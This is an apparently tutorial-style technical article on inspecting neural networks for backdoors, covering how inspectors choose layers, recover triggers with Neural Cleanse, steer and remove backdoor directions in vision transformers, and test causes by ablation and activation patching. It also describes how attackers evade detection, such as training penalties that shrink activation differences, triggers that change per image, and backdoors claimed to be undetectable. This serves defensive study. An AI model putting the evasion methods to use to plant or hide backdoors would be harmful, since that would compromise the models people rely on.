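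Yang and colleagues write that the overlap for triggered images generally shrinks in deeper layers, except in those two attacks. In their table, WaNet also rises until layer 13 before it falls. These three attacks are the only ones in the table that used PreActResNet-18, so the different pattern may come from the network design rather than the kind of trigger. Training all eight attacks on both designs would separate the two explanations.

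The choice of layer also affected detection. Yang and colleagues built a detector that searches for an input that raises one class's score far above the others, while penalising inputs that resemble ordinary members of that class. It needs ten clean images per class but does not need the trigger. The detector detected a BadNets attack and identified its target in 74% of trials when resemblance was measured at the ninth convolutional layer, and in 96% when it was measured at the last. The same change raised the figure from 56% to 70% on a harder version of the attack, and raised accuracy on clean networks from 88% to 96%. Each percentage comes from only ten networks tested five times, but detection never became worse with depth in either attack.

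### Twelfth-layer neurons in clean and backdoored networks

An inspector also needs to see the same layer in a benign network. Neither of these depth studies shows this, but the twelfth-layer comparison in *UNIT*, mentioned earlier, does. The researchers used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and selected the most important 1% of neurons with Shap, a tool that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. They recorded those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, then plotted the values using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

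In the backdoored networks, activations were much higher on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, clearly separating the two sets. The clean network showed no such separation, although its first layer almost certainly responded to the trigger, a visible BadNets patch. By the twelfth layer, that response had either faded or become too small to show among the selected neurons.

However, the researchers tested the clean network only with the BadNets patch. The backdoored networks had other triggers too, including an Instagram filter that might well shift twelfth-layer activations even in a clean network. The researchers also selected neurons by their importance for poisoned images. In a backdoored network, these are likely to be the neurons that respond to the trigger, which makes a visible separation more likely.

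The result depends on looking at selected neurons. According to the paper, some attacks reduce the difference between clean and poisoned images across a whole layer but leave it visible in individual neurons. Averaging a late layer over all its channels can therefore hide a response that is clear in a few of them.

Attackers can also reduce the activation differences directly. In a further experiment, the *UNIT* researchers added a penalty to the training of a BadNets network for every difference between its clean and triggered activations, summed over all layers:

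$$\text{penalty} = \alpha \sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert F^l(x) - F^l(\hat{x})\rVert_2^2$$

Here $F^l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 100, the measured difference fell by a factor of 74, from 0.1108 to 0.0015. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.4%. The size of a difference, at any depth, is therefore a poor guide to how well the attack works. The researchers could still stop the attack by capping unusually large activations, so the small remaining differences were enough to make it work.

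### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

The results so far come from convolutional networks. Karayalçin and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The network bases its prediction on a separate classification token, which combines information from the others. Vision transformers have no convolutional activation maps in their later layers, so layer numbers are not comparable between the two architectures.

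The averaged difference between triggered and clean activations, which the researchers later removed from the weights, gives a backdoor direction for each layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat{x}_i^{\,l} - x_i^{\,l}\big)$$

Before removing this direction, they tested it with activation steering. They added it to the activations of clean images to see whether the network would predict the attacker's class, and subtracted it from the activations of triggered images to see whether the network would predict the correct label again.

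| Average over 33 networks (%) | Clean images sent to the target class | Triggered images given their correct label |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | not applicable | 2.1 |
| Steering the classification token | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| Steering all tokens | 93.7 | 53.8 |

The best layer depended on the trigger. For fixed patterns such as a BadNets patch, adding the direction to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. The classification token had almost no effect there. Its influence then rose sharply over two or three layers, and this rise came earlier for faint triggers spread across the image, such as WaNet's warping, than for fixed patterns. The researchers suggest that each patch can detect a faint distributed trigger by itself, while a fixed pattern requires the network to take position into account.

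Adding the average difference caused by a fixed patch in the earliest layers is close to stamping the patch on the image, so success there does not show that those layers contain a trigger detector. The equivalent step in a convolutional network would be to add the trigger's difference to a first layer's values before ReLU. If the background under the trigger is the same, this reproduces the triggered activations exactly, whether or not the filters learned anything about the trigger.

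To remove the direction, the researchers changed the weights that write to the tokens:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the direction from a single chosen layer, scaled to length 1. Across the same 33 networks, 64.7% of triggered images regained their correct label, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The main failure was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a fixed picture into the whole image. With 5% of the training images poisoned, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%.

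Some of the successful removals did damage that is hard to see in overall accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 network attacked with TrojanNN, a patch trigger, recall fell from 90% to 0% while clean accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. The recall figures appear to be for the target class, which makes up just 1% of the test images. If so, removing the backdoor also stopped the network from recognising that class, so the removed direction must have contained ordinary evidence for the class as well as the trigger. This is a risk of inspecting layers close to the decision, where a large difference may partly reflect the changed prediction.

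### A rule for choosing layers

For convolutional networks, these results support choosing an early layer according to the trigger and then checking it against a later one. The inspector first needs to know how much of the image one value in a map can depend on. This width, called the receptive field, grows with each layer:

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = 1$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter's width and $s_l$ is the number of positions it moves at each step. Averaging steps also count as layers. In a network of 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive fields are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 pixels wide, so the fifth layer is the first that can cover a whole 10×10 square.

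| Trigger | Where to start | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Small enough for one first-layer filter, high contrast, always the same | First layer | Whether the response continues in the layer of interest and the two before it |
| Larger than one filter, high contrast, always the same | First layer whose receptive field covers the trigger | First-layer maps, to confirm the trigger's position |
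| Low contrast or spread over the whole image | Second half of the network, channel by channel | First-layer values before ReLU |
| Different in size, angle or pattern from image to image | Second half of the network | Difference maps for single images, since an average can cancel |
| Unknown | Layer of interest, found with clean images | Images whose similarity to their predicted class is unusually low |

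The chessboard trigger used by Yang and colleagues has low contrast, changing each pixel by at most 3 on a scale of 255. The absolute weights in the invented upright-stroke filter add up to 3.5, so the trigger could change the filter's output by at most 3.5 × 3/255, or about 0.04. A thin upright stroke gives 1.45. The trigger's effect would be almost invisible in a first-layer map scaled to show ordinary strokes, yet an attack with this trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time.

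The inspector should choose the layers before looking at triggered images, because searching many layers raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many filters does. The layer-of-interest method avoids this search by selecting layers using only clean images. Each chosen layer also needs its own benign comparison.

The weakest part of the rule is its preference for late layers when triggers are large, faint or variable. None of the four convolutional studies compared how well the first layer and a later one distinguish backdoored networks from benign ones. The layer-of-interest search started halfway through the network, Yang and colleagues measured from layer 5 onward, and the clean-network comparison in *UNIT* used only layer 12. A fair test would be to train many benign and backdoored networks, give them all the same triggers, and measure how well each layer separates the two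 groups. If the first layer did as well as the later ones, inspectors would have little reason to give up its spatial detail.

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for backdoors in transformers using only the weights, by checking whether early layers wrote unusually strongly in the direction of one class's score. This clearly exposed two faint triggers, WaNet and Bpp, but did not work for patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Shortcut connections in a transformer let an early layer contribute almost directly to the final representation. Residual convolutional networks also have shortcuts. If the same early signatures appeared in them, the advice to start late for faint triggers would have to change.

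## When ordinary-looking maps miss a backdoor

The four-run comparison requires a triggered input, which an inspector can't make without knowing the trigger. The inspector may find nothing using clean images alone, because a filter dedicated to the trigger can output 0 on all of them. The invented filter from the one-pixel example gives 0 along a thin upright stroke. If its surrounding weights were −0.6 instead of −0.3, it would also give 0 at the ends of strokes, and its map would be black for almost every ordinary digit. A lone white pixel would still produce 1.1.

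A black map by itself is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a filter with near-zero weights also produces one. A filter with large weights that never activates on clean images is more unusual, but it may just respond to something those images happen to lack.

Guessing the trigger works only in the simplest cases. A 28×28 image has 784 places for one white pixel, and an inspector could try them all. A black-and-white 4×4 patch has 65,536 possible patterns and 625 positions, or about 41 million combinations. With 256 shades of grey, a 4×4 patch has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible patterns for each position.

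If the backdoor relies on a dedicated first-layer filter, an inspector can look for the trigger using the filter weights. The patch that activates a filter most strongly is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. For the dedicated filter, this patch is the trigger itself, one white pixel on a black background. The digit network has 16 filters and 576 positions, so the inspector can stamp each of the 9,216 candidates on clean images and check whether any of them sends most images to the same class. This method fails if the network detects the trigger by combining several ordinary filters, as the traffic-sign networks may have done.

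### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for the pattern by optimisation. Wang, Yao and colleagues developed a widely used version in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Their method works from the network's predictions, and needs its weights and some correctly labelled clean images. They decided against looking for anomalies in the network's internal activations because they thought it would be hard to find a rule that worked across networks.

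The method takes one class at a time and assumes that it is the attacker's target, $t$. It stamps a pattern on clean images using the same formula as data poisoning, but now the mask $m$ and the pattern $p$ are unknown. For the digit network, that makes 1,568 numbers to find. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, which lets the search change it gradually. The search adjusts all these numbers to minimise

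$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(t,\,f(\hat{x}_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Lowering the loss $\ell$ makes the network more confident that the $N$ stamped images belong to class $t$. The size of the mask, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, is the sum of its values, so a mask that fully covers 16 pixels has size 16. Without a penalty on mask size, the search could cover the whole image with a picture of the target digit. The weight $\lambda$ balances the loss against the mask size, and the method adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as $t$ once stamped.

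The search can usually find such a pattern even in a benign network, so the sign of a backdoor is the pattern's small size. Making a network classify every digit as a 7 normally takes a large change to the images, but if the network has a backdoor for 7, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

Neural Cleanse therefore repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes $s_1, \dots, s_K$. It finds their median, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of class $t$ is

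$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

Suppose the ten digits have pattern sizes of 12, 45, 52, 58, 64, 70, 76, 82, 90 and 100. The median is 67, and the MAD is 15. The class with size 12 has an index of 55 / 22.2 = 2.5, so the method flags it. The next smallest, at 45, has an index of 1.0.

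Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Each had a class with an index above 3, while their clean counterparts had none above 2. This is good evidence that the method can detect such backdoors, but weaker evidence that it rarely raises false alarms. Two of the backdoored networks shared a clean counterpart, so there were only five clean networks. A test that wrongly flagged 45% of clean networks would still have a one in 20 chance of correctly clearing all five.

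The threshold of 2 can also produce false alarms, because the method applies it to every class. If the sizes for ordinary classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would be far enough below the median to be flagged. A benign ten-class network would then have a 21% chance of a false alarm. In a backdoored face network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the real target and 23 other classes, close to the predicted 29. But it flagged no classes in the clean version of the same network, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide.

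The full search on that face network took 5.2 hours, or about 15 seconds per class. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones and a random sample for comparison.

### Using a recovered pattern in the map comparison

An inspector can stamp a recovered pattern on clean images, but the pattern may not look like the real trigger. Activation in the table is the average over the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the backdoor.

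| Network | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered pattern | Activation, clean images | Activation, recovered pattern | Activation, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.9 | 270.1 | 304.1 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 137.2 | 1,003.6 | 1,172.3 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
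| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The first four networks learned a white square as their trigger, and the recovered patterns appeared in the same corner as the square. The two Trojan networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. Their recovered patterns looked different from the real triggers, appeared elsewhere in the image and were 6 to 11 times smaller. Even so, the recovered patterns sent nearly all images to the target class and excited many of the same deep neurons as the real triggers, though less strongly.

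The first layer may respond quite differently to the two patterns, because its output before ReLU depends directly on the pixel change. Suppose the real trigger is one white pixel on black, but the search returns two neighbouring pixels, each half as bright. Both patterns have size 1. The trigger-dedicated filter, centred on one of the two pixels, gives 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.35, compared with 1.1 for the real trigger. If a response of 0.3 is enough to activate the backdoor, both patterns activate it, and little steers the search towards the real pixel. A modest first-layer response to a recovered pattern therefore doesn't rule out a dedicated filter.

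The inspector should stamp the pattern on clean images that the search didn't use, confirm that it still sends them to the flagged class, and then make the four runs. Rounding the mask to zeros and ones gives a tidier pattern but can stop the attack from working, so the inspector needs to measure the attack success rate again.

Running the same pattern through a benign model is not a fair control by itself, because the search chose the pattern for its effect on the suspect model. The inspector should also search the benign model for a pattern that leads to the same class, and compare how each model's filters respond to its own pattern. The patterns recovered for the suspect model's other classes are also useful, because a filter that responds strongly to all ten patterns probably responds to high contrast in general.

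### Where inversion fails

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that most classes have no backdoor and that the trigger works on images from every class. Wang and colleagues tested how far they could relax the first two assumptions.

| Network | Classes | Largest trigger detected, as a share of the image | Most infected classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 18% | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% | 8 |
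| Faces | 65 | not reported | 24 |
| Faces | 1,283 | 39% | 375 |

As a trigger gets larger, so does the recovered pattern, until it looks no different from the patterns recovered for ordinary classes. Infecting many classes, each with its own trigger, makes small patterns common, so they no longer count as outliers. In the traffic-sign test with many infected classes, the searches recovered the right triggers even when the anomaly index missed them, so an inspector who looked at the patterns could have spotted the backdoors.

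Several triggers can also lead to the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class, and one search found only one of them. They had to repeat the search and repair the network three times before all nine had success rates below 5%.

The all-to-all digit attack breaks the method's assumptions more thoroughly. Its trigger does not send all the digits to one class, so the standard search probably has no unusually small pattern to find. Searching separately for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits might work, since the trigger links ten of those pairs. Wang and colleagues found the backdoor this way in a digit network with one infected pair, but they did not try it on an all-to-all attack.

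More recently, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, and it did not reliably identify the target in any of them. However, they used the default settings, which search for a pattern that works on images from all classes, while each of their backdoors redirected images from only one class. A search over pairs of source and target classes would have been a fairer test of trigger inversion.

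Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *TRIGS*, avoid reconstructing the trigger, partly because the rules for judging recovered patterns can produce false positives. For each class, they compute one image that maximises its score and another that minimises it. The trigger may leave traces in any of these images, since adding it is an easy way to lower the score of every class but the target. They then train a second classifier to recognise backdoored networks from the full set of images. They report better results than earlier detectors on two public collections of convolutional networks. However, the inspector needs both benign and backdoored networks to train the classifier, which only determines whether a network is backdoored and doesn't provide a pattern to use in the map comparison.

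### Tests on game-playing agents

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) tried existing defences on agents that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, which trains a network to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The trigger was a 3×3 patch in the top left corner of the screen. The agent learned to respond to the patch with one particular action in the targeted attack and with random actions in the untargeted attack.

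Both attacks worked in the game Breakout. With the patch on screen, a normal agent lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life, while the backdoored agents lasted between 20 and 26. Without the patch, the backdoored agents did about as well as the normal one.

Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the real patch from the targeted Breakout agent. It failed to identify the trigger in the untargeted agent, producing a different pattern for each of the game's four actions. Kiourti and colleagues had expected this failure because the trigger spread the agent's choices over all the actions, leaving no single target to search for. They judged both results by eye and reported no anomaly index, so the targeted result shows that the search can recover a patch, but not that the outlier test would have flagged it.

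They also tried activation clustering, which looks for poisoned examples in the training data. It collects the inputs that produced a particular output, reduces their last-layer activations to a few dimensions, and divides them into two groups of similar points. If the trigger causes that output for a different reason than ordinary inputs do, the poisoned examples should form their own group.

For the targeted agent, the method did not separate poisoned states from clean ones. Only 20,000 of the 80 million training states (0.025%) contained the trigger, which Kiourti and colleagues considered too few to form a group. The agent also seemed to choose the target action on clean screens for two different reasons, so the method divided the clean states instead. Even when poisoned states made up 10% of the sample, the method grouped them with clean ones. Dividing the sample into three groups did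 separate the poisoned states, but the researchers recognised this only because they already knew which states were poisoned.

The patch was clearly visible against the background. An inspector looking at a poisoned screen could probably have seen it in a first-layer map or on the screen itself, but would first have had to find one of the 20,000 poisoned screens among 80 million.

### Faint, image-wide and changing triggers

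Some triggers are hard to see even in a map of a triggered image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) used four kinds of trigger, including a white 3×3 patch and a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image at 20% strength. On a 32×32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the patch changes at most 9 of the 1,024 pixels, by up to 1 each. The blended picture can change every pixel, but by no more than 0.2.

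The first layer's response to the blended picture is easy to work out. If $p$ is the picture, the output of filter $j$ before ReLU is

$$Z_j(\hat{x}) = 0.8\,Z_j(x) + 0.2\,Z_j(p)$$

The map is therefore an ordinary one at slightly reduced strength, with a faint copy of the filter's response to Hello Kitty mixed in.

A short calculation shows why such a trigger is hard to see but easy for a network to use. Suppose the inspector has a triggered image without its clean copy, so the filter's ordinary variation from image to image acts as noise. Let this noise have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 and be independent at each position of a 30×30 map. If a trigger adds $s$ to the output at $n$ positions, then adding those positions together gives a signal of $ns$ and noise of $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$:

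$$\text{ratio at one position} = \frac{s}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio for the sum} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,s}{\sigma}$$

| | Small patch | Image-wide trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Positions changed | 9 | 900 |
| Change at each position | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio at one position | 5 | 0.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio for the sum | 15 | 15 |
| Average change over the whole map | 0.005 | 0.05 |

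The largest of 900 noise values is typically about 0.32, so the patch stands out and the image-wide trigger doesn't. A later layer that adds up the right positions can still detect both equally well. It can also combine channels, and if 16 filters respond equally and their noise is independent, this increases the signal-to-noise ratio by another factor of four. The gain from adding positions is smaller in real images because neighbouring positions tend to vary together. Real triggers also raise some positions and lower others, so the later layer needs weights with matching signs.

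If the inspector has the clean copy, subtracting its map removes the noise and makes a change of 0.05 easy to measure. The average over the whole map is then a useful summary, even though averaging almost hides a small patch. However, a benign model with similar filters would give much the same result.

WaNet, another of the triggers Abad and colleagues used, warps the image slightly. Warping leaves areas of uniform colour unchanged, so the changes appear along edges. On a 0-to-1 scale, moving a black-to-white edge by a fifth of a pixel changes the pixels along it by about 0.2. The difference map is a faint outline of whatever the photograph shows. That outline differs from image to image, so averaging the signed maps cancels much of it.

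The remaining trigger, Input-Aware, uses a second network to generate a different pattern for each image. These patterns can change the image a lot. Abad and colleagues compared clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The score was 0.94 for the white patch but only 0.01 for the Input-Aware patterns. Those patterns would probably be obvious in a difference map, but the inspector has to obtain one first, and a search for a single pattern that works on every image may not find anything. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that inversion tools work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the image.

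### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

The patterns recovered from the two Trojan networks suggest that a backdoor can respond to something quite unlike its original trigger. Abad and colleagues deliberately searched for such alternative triggers. They computed a backdoor direction, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for transformers, from a convolutional network's activations just before the final layer. They then altered the pixels of clean images to raise the target class's score and push the activations in that direction.

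On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger, the original patch had a success rate of 97.3%. The new patterns reached 99.8% without changing any pixel by more than 32 on a 0–255 scale. Many still worked after two repair methods, BAN and NAD, had retrained the network to remove the backdoor.

| Success rate on CIFAR-10 (%) | Original trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
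|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended picture | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs disabled the original triggers but left the backdoors in place. Their evidence is incomplete because they computed a separate pattern for each image, and images altered by small, individually tailored changes (adversarial examples) can often fool a clean network too. They report how clean networks responded to the original triggers, but not the results of running the same search on a clean network. Eggen and colleagues did test their optimised triggers on clean networks, and found that the triggers sent between 0% and 96% of images to the target class, depending on the network and the classes.

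The match with the backdoor direction doesn't show that the backdoor is responsible either, because that direction can also contain ordinary evidence for the target class. On the network with the patch trigger, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the direction also produced the target class for 98.2% of images, with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. Running both searches on a clean network would show how much the backdoor contributes.

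An inspector can't clear a model just because one pattern has no effect. After a repair, even the original trigger may do nothing while other patterns still activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues point out that detection is easier in one respect because other patterns can work, since the inspector only needs to find one of them and it doesn't have to be the attacker's.

### Backdoors beyond the reach of first-layer maps

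Some backdoors leave no sign in the first layer, so no input pattern can reveal them there. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hardware fault can introduce a trigger after the first layer, leaving no trace in the input image. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows that a trigger detector can be part of the network's design instead of its learned weights, so it can survive retraining from scratch.

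As Eggen and colleagues explain, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors escape every efficient detection method, even one with full access to the weights. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units and assumes a statistical problem called sparse PCA is too hard to solve efficiently. Eggen and colleagues adapted the idea to ResNet-18 and vision transformers, but they only conjecture that their version is undetectable, and they assume the inspector has no clean model for comparison. Their backdoored networks have the same first layer as the clean ones, so any given image, with or without the trigger, produces the same first-layer activation maps in both.

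## Testing whether the response causes the misclassification

An inspector who finds a bright spot over the trigger might conclude that a filter responds to the trigger, that the model has learned an unusual response to it, or that the response changes the output. A difference map computed before ReLU is enough to show that a filter responds. To show that the response is unusual, the inspector needs to compare the model with several benign models and test control patches. To show that the response changes the output, the inspector has to alter it and see whether the prediction changes.

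A network can have an unusual first-layer filter that responds to the trigger but doesn't cause the misclassification. For example, training could produce a filter tuned to the trigger but leave the second layer multiplying its output by almost zero, so switching the filter off would have almost no effect. A network can also have a working backdoor without any unusual first-layer filter, as may have happened in the traffic-sign networks.

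### Comparing behaviour first

Before looking for a cause, the inspector should check that the trigger changes predictions, by comparing the two models' attack success rates on the trigger and on control patches. The results below are invented and assume that the suspected target is the digit 7.

| Share of other digits labelled 7 | Benign model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.1% | 0.1% |
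| Trigger | 0.2% | 98% |
| Control patches, highest of 20 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The trigger makes the suspect model classify most digits as 7, but the control patches do not, and the trigger does not have this effect in the benign model. If the control patches had also sent most digits to 7, the suspect model might label anything odd-looking as a 7. If the trigger had also changed the benign model's answers to 7, the patch might cover part of the digit or contain real evidence for the target class, just as a photograph of a stop sign pasted onto another image can make any good traffic-sign network classify the image as a stop sign.

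SentiNet, which Abbasi and colleagues describe in their survey, finds the region of an image that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other images. If those images then receive the same wrong label, the region is acting as a reusable trigger. An inspector could do this with a single suspicious photograph, but should use the same control as before and also paste the region onto the benign model's inputs.

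The number of images limits how precise these rates are. If none of 200 stamped images receives the target label, the true rate could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as 1.5%.

A result like the one in the table is reason enough to reject the model, so a user who only has to decide whether to deploy it can stop here. The remaining tests check whether a particular filter is responsible. They are useful for repairing the network or for learning whether the first-layer map was informative.

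### Switching off the suspected channel

To ablate a channel, the inspector sets its activation map to zero at every position for every image and leaves the other channels unchanged. This is safest to do after the non-linear function. Setting the filter's weights to zero may not be enough in a network with batch normalisation, which can shift the resulting zeros to another constant.

The inspector then measures clean accuracy and attack success rate again, along with robust accuracy, which Huang and Bu (2023) define in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor* as the share of triggered images that receive their correct label. Their results show that a trigger can still cause errors when it rarely produces the attacker's chosen label. After they applied fine-pruning, an older repair method, to a traffic-sign network backdoored with WaNet, the attack success rate fell to 0.05% and clean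 accuracy was 98.8%, but the network labelled only 13.2% of the triggered signs correctly.

The inspector should also ablate control channels, one at a time, choosing ones that are about as active on clean images as the suspected channel. Switching off a channel that never activates on clean images can't affect clean accuracy. The digit network is small enough for the inspector to ablate all 15 other first-layer channels. Suppose that switching off the suspected channel lowers the attack success rate from 99% to 3%, while switching off any other leaves it above 95%. The attack then clearly depends on the suspected channel specifically. The size of the gap matters more than the ranking, since one of the 16 channels will have the largest effect even if the differences are just noise.

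Ablation can also damage the network's ordinary function. The invented upright-stroke filter responds to handwriting as well as to the white pixel, so setting its map to zero removes evidence about both the digit and the trigger. If the attack success rate then changes, the inspector can't tell which loss caused the change.

Ablation could give the wrong answer for some backdoors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that a backdoor might work by suppressing neurons that clean images normally activate. Setting such a neuron to zero would imitate the trigger's effect, so triggered images would still be misclassified, and some clean images might be too.

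### Copying activations between runs

Copying activations from one run to another avoids much of this damage. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes this technique, activation patching, as a way to determine causal influence by replacing internal activations. The inspector runs the network on clean and triggered versions of an image and saves the first-layer maps from both. They then repeat the triggered run, but replace the suspected channel's map with the one from the clean run. If the correct label returns, the attack needed that channel's response on this image.

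The reverse test runs the network on the clean image but replaces the suspected channel's map with the one from the triggered run. If the network now gives the attacker's label, that channel's response is enough to cause the misclassification, even when the other 15 channels keep their maps from the clean image.

For the upright-stroke filter, copying the clean map removes the mark in the corner but keeps the response to the stroke. The invented trigger-dedicated filter outputs 0 on an ordinary digit, so copying its clean map has the same effect on a triggered image as setting the map to zero. If the trigger works by suppressing a channel, copying the clean map restores the missing activation.

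The label changes only when one class's score overtakes another's, so a channel can contribute to the attack without changing the label by itself. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) therefore measures the difference between two classes' scores. For an inspector, the useful difference is

$$\delta = \text{score}_{\text{target}} - \text{score}_{\text{true}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means the target class scores higher than the true one. If replacing a channel lowers $\delta$ from 7 to 1, that channel has contributed a lot, even though the target class still scores higher.

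Replacing the whole first layer at once can't show whether the response causes the misclassification. The digit network's later layers receive information about the image only through its 16 first-layer maps, so copying all 16 from the clean run always reproduces the clean prediction. This would happen in any network of this design, with or without a backdoor.

Averages can hide images on which the explanation fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, each a small part of a language model that supposedly performs one task. It replaced activations with those from other inputs and searched for the inputs where the circuit's output differed most from the full model's. Two of the three circuits failed to match the full model even on ordinary inputs from their task. An inspector should likewise look at the images where copying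 the clean map did not restore the correct label.

These tests are practical on a small network. The hackathon write-up *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* works out the hidden labelling rule of a digit classifier that has no known backdoor, then checks the explanation with interventions.

### When a real contributor looks unnecessary

Suppose two first-layer channels, A and B, both detect the trigger. The next table gives $\delta$ for two invented networks, assuming the channels' contributions are additive. In one network, either channel is enough to cause the misclassification, while in the other the attack needs both.

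| Run | $\delta$ if either channel is enough | $\delta$ if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | −4 | −4 |
| Triggered image | +7 | +1 |
| Triggered image, A's clean map | +1 | −2 |
| Triggered image, B's clean map | +2 | −1 |
| Triggered image, both clean maps | −4 | −4 |
| Clean image, A's triggered map | +2 | −1 |
| Clean image, B's triggered map | +1 | −2 |

In the network where either channel is enough, removing A's or B's response alone leaves the attacker's label in place. An inspector who looked only at the attack success rate would conclude that neither channel mattered. However, $\delta$ falls in both cases, which shows that each channel contributes. The reverse test also shows this, because either channel's triggered map changes the label by itself.

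When a backdoor needs the responses of two channels, copying only one triggered map into a clean image's run doesn't change the label, which could mislead the inspector into ruling out both channels. Replacing either triggered map with its clean counterpart does stop the attack, so the inspector needs to copy in both directions.

With more channels, the inspector may have to test groups of them. The digit network's 16 filters form 65,536 possible groups, and the network is small enough to test them all. A layer with 64 filters has about 18 billion billion groups, which is too many to test. The inspector can instead rank the channels by how strongly they respond to the trigger, then remove the top one, the top two, and so on. After searching many groups, the inspector should confirm the chosen one on new images, since it may have looked best by luck.

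The sum of the effects of removing each channel individually can be larger or smaller than the effect of removing the whole group, because a later ReLU can block one channel's effect until another channel is also active.

### Pruning channels that clean images rarely use

Most published ablations of backdoored networks come from research on repairing them. Pruning permanently removes a set of channels, and if this repairs the network, that is some evidence that the backdoor depended on those channels. These studies mostly prune many channels together, often in late layers, so they provide little evidence about any single first-layer filter.

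Liu and colleagues tested the idea on three backdoors: one in a face-recognition network, triggered by a pair of sunglasses; one in a network for spoken digits, triggered by a noise pattern; and one in a traffic-sign detector, triggered by a Post-it note. They ranked the channels in the last convolutional layer by average activation on clean inputs and removed the least active first, a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger.

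| Network | Attack success rate before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. In all three networks, the attack success rate fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the channels had been removed. The first channels removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The attack failed well before the ordinary task did, so some of the removed channels must have mattered much more to the backdoor than to clean inputs, but the experiment doesn't identify which.

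A channel can be essential to both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and a simple ablation can't separate its two roles. Liu and colleagues trained networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small set of neurons. When they pruned the face recognition network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. In the spoken-digit network, pruning enough to reduce the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%.

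Retraining the pruned network on clean data, the second half of fine-pruning, helped in both situations. Retraining alone reduced the ordinary spoken-digit attack's success rate from 77% to 43.5%, while pruning followed by retraining reduced it to 2%. The researchers explain that retraining on clean inputs leaves neurons unchanged if no clean input activates them. But retraining changes many weights at once, so the result after retraining doesn't isolate the effect of pruning the channels.

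### Pruning channels with unusually large weights

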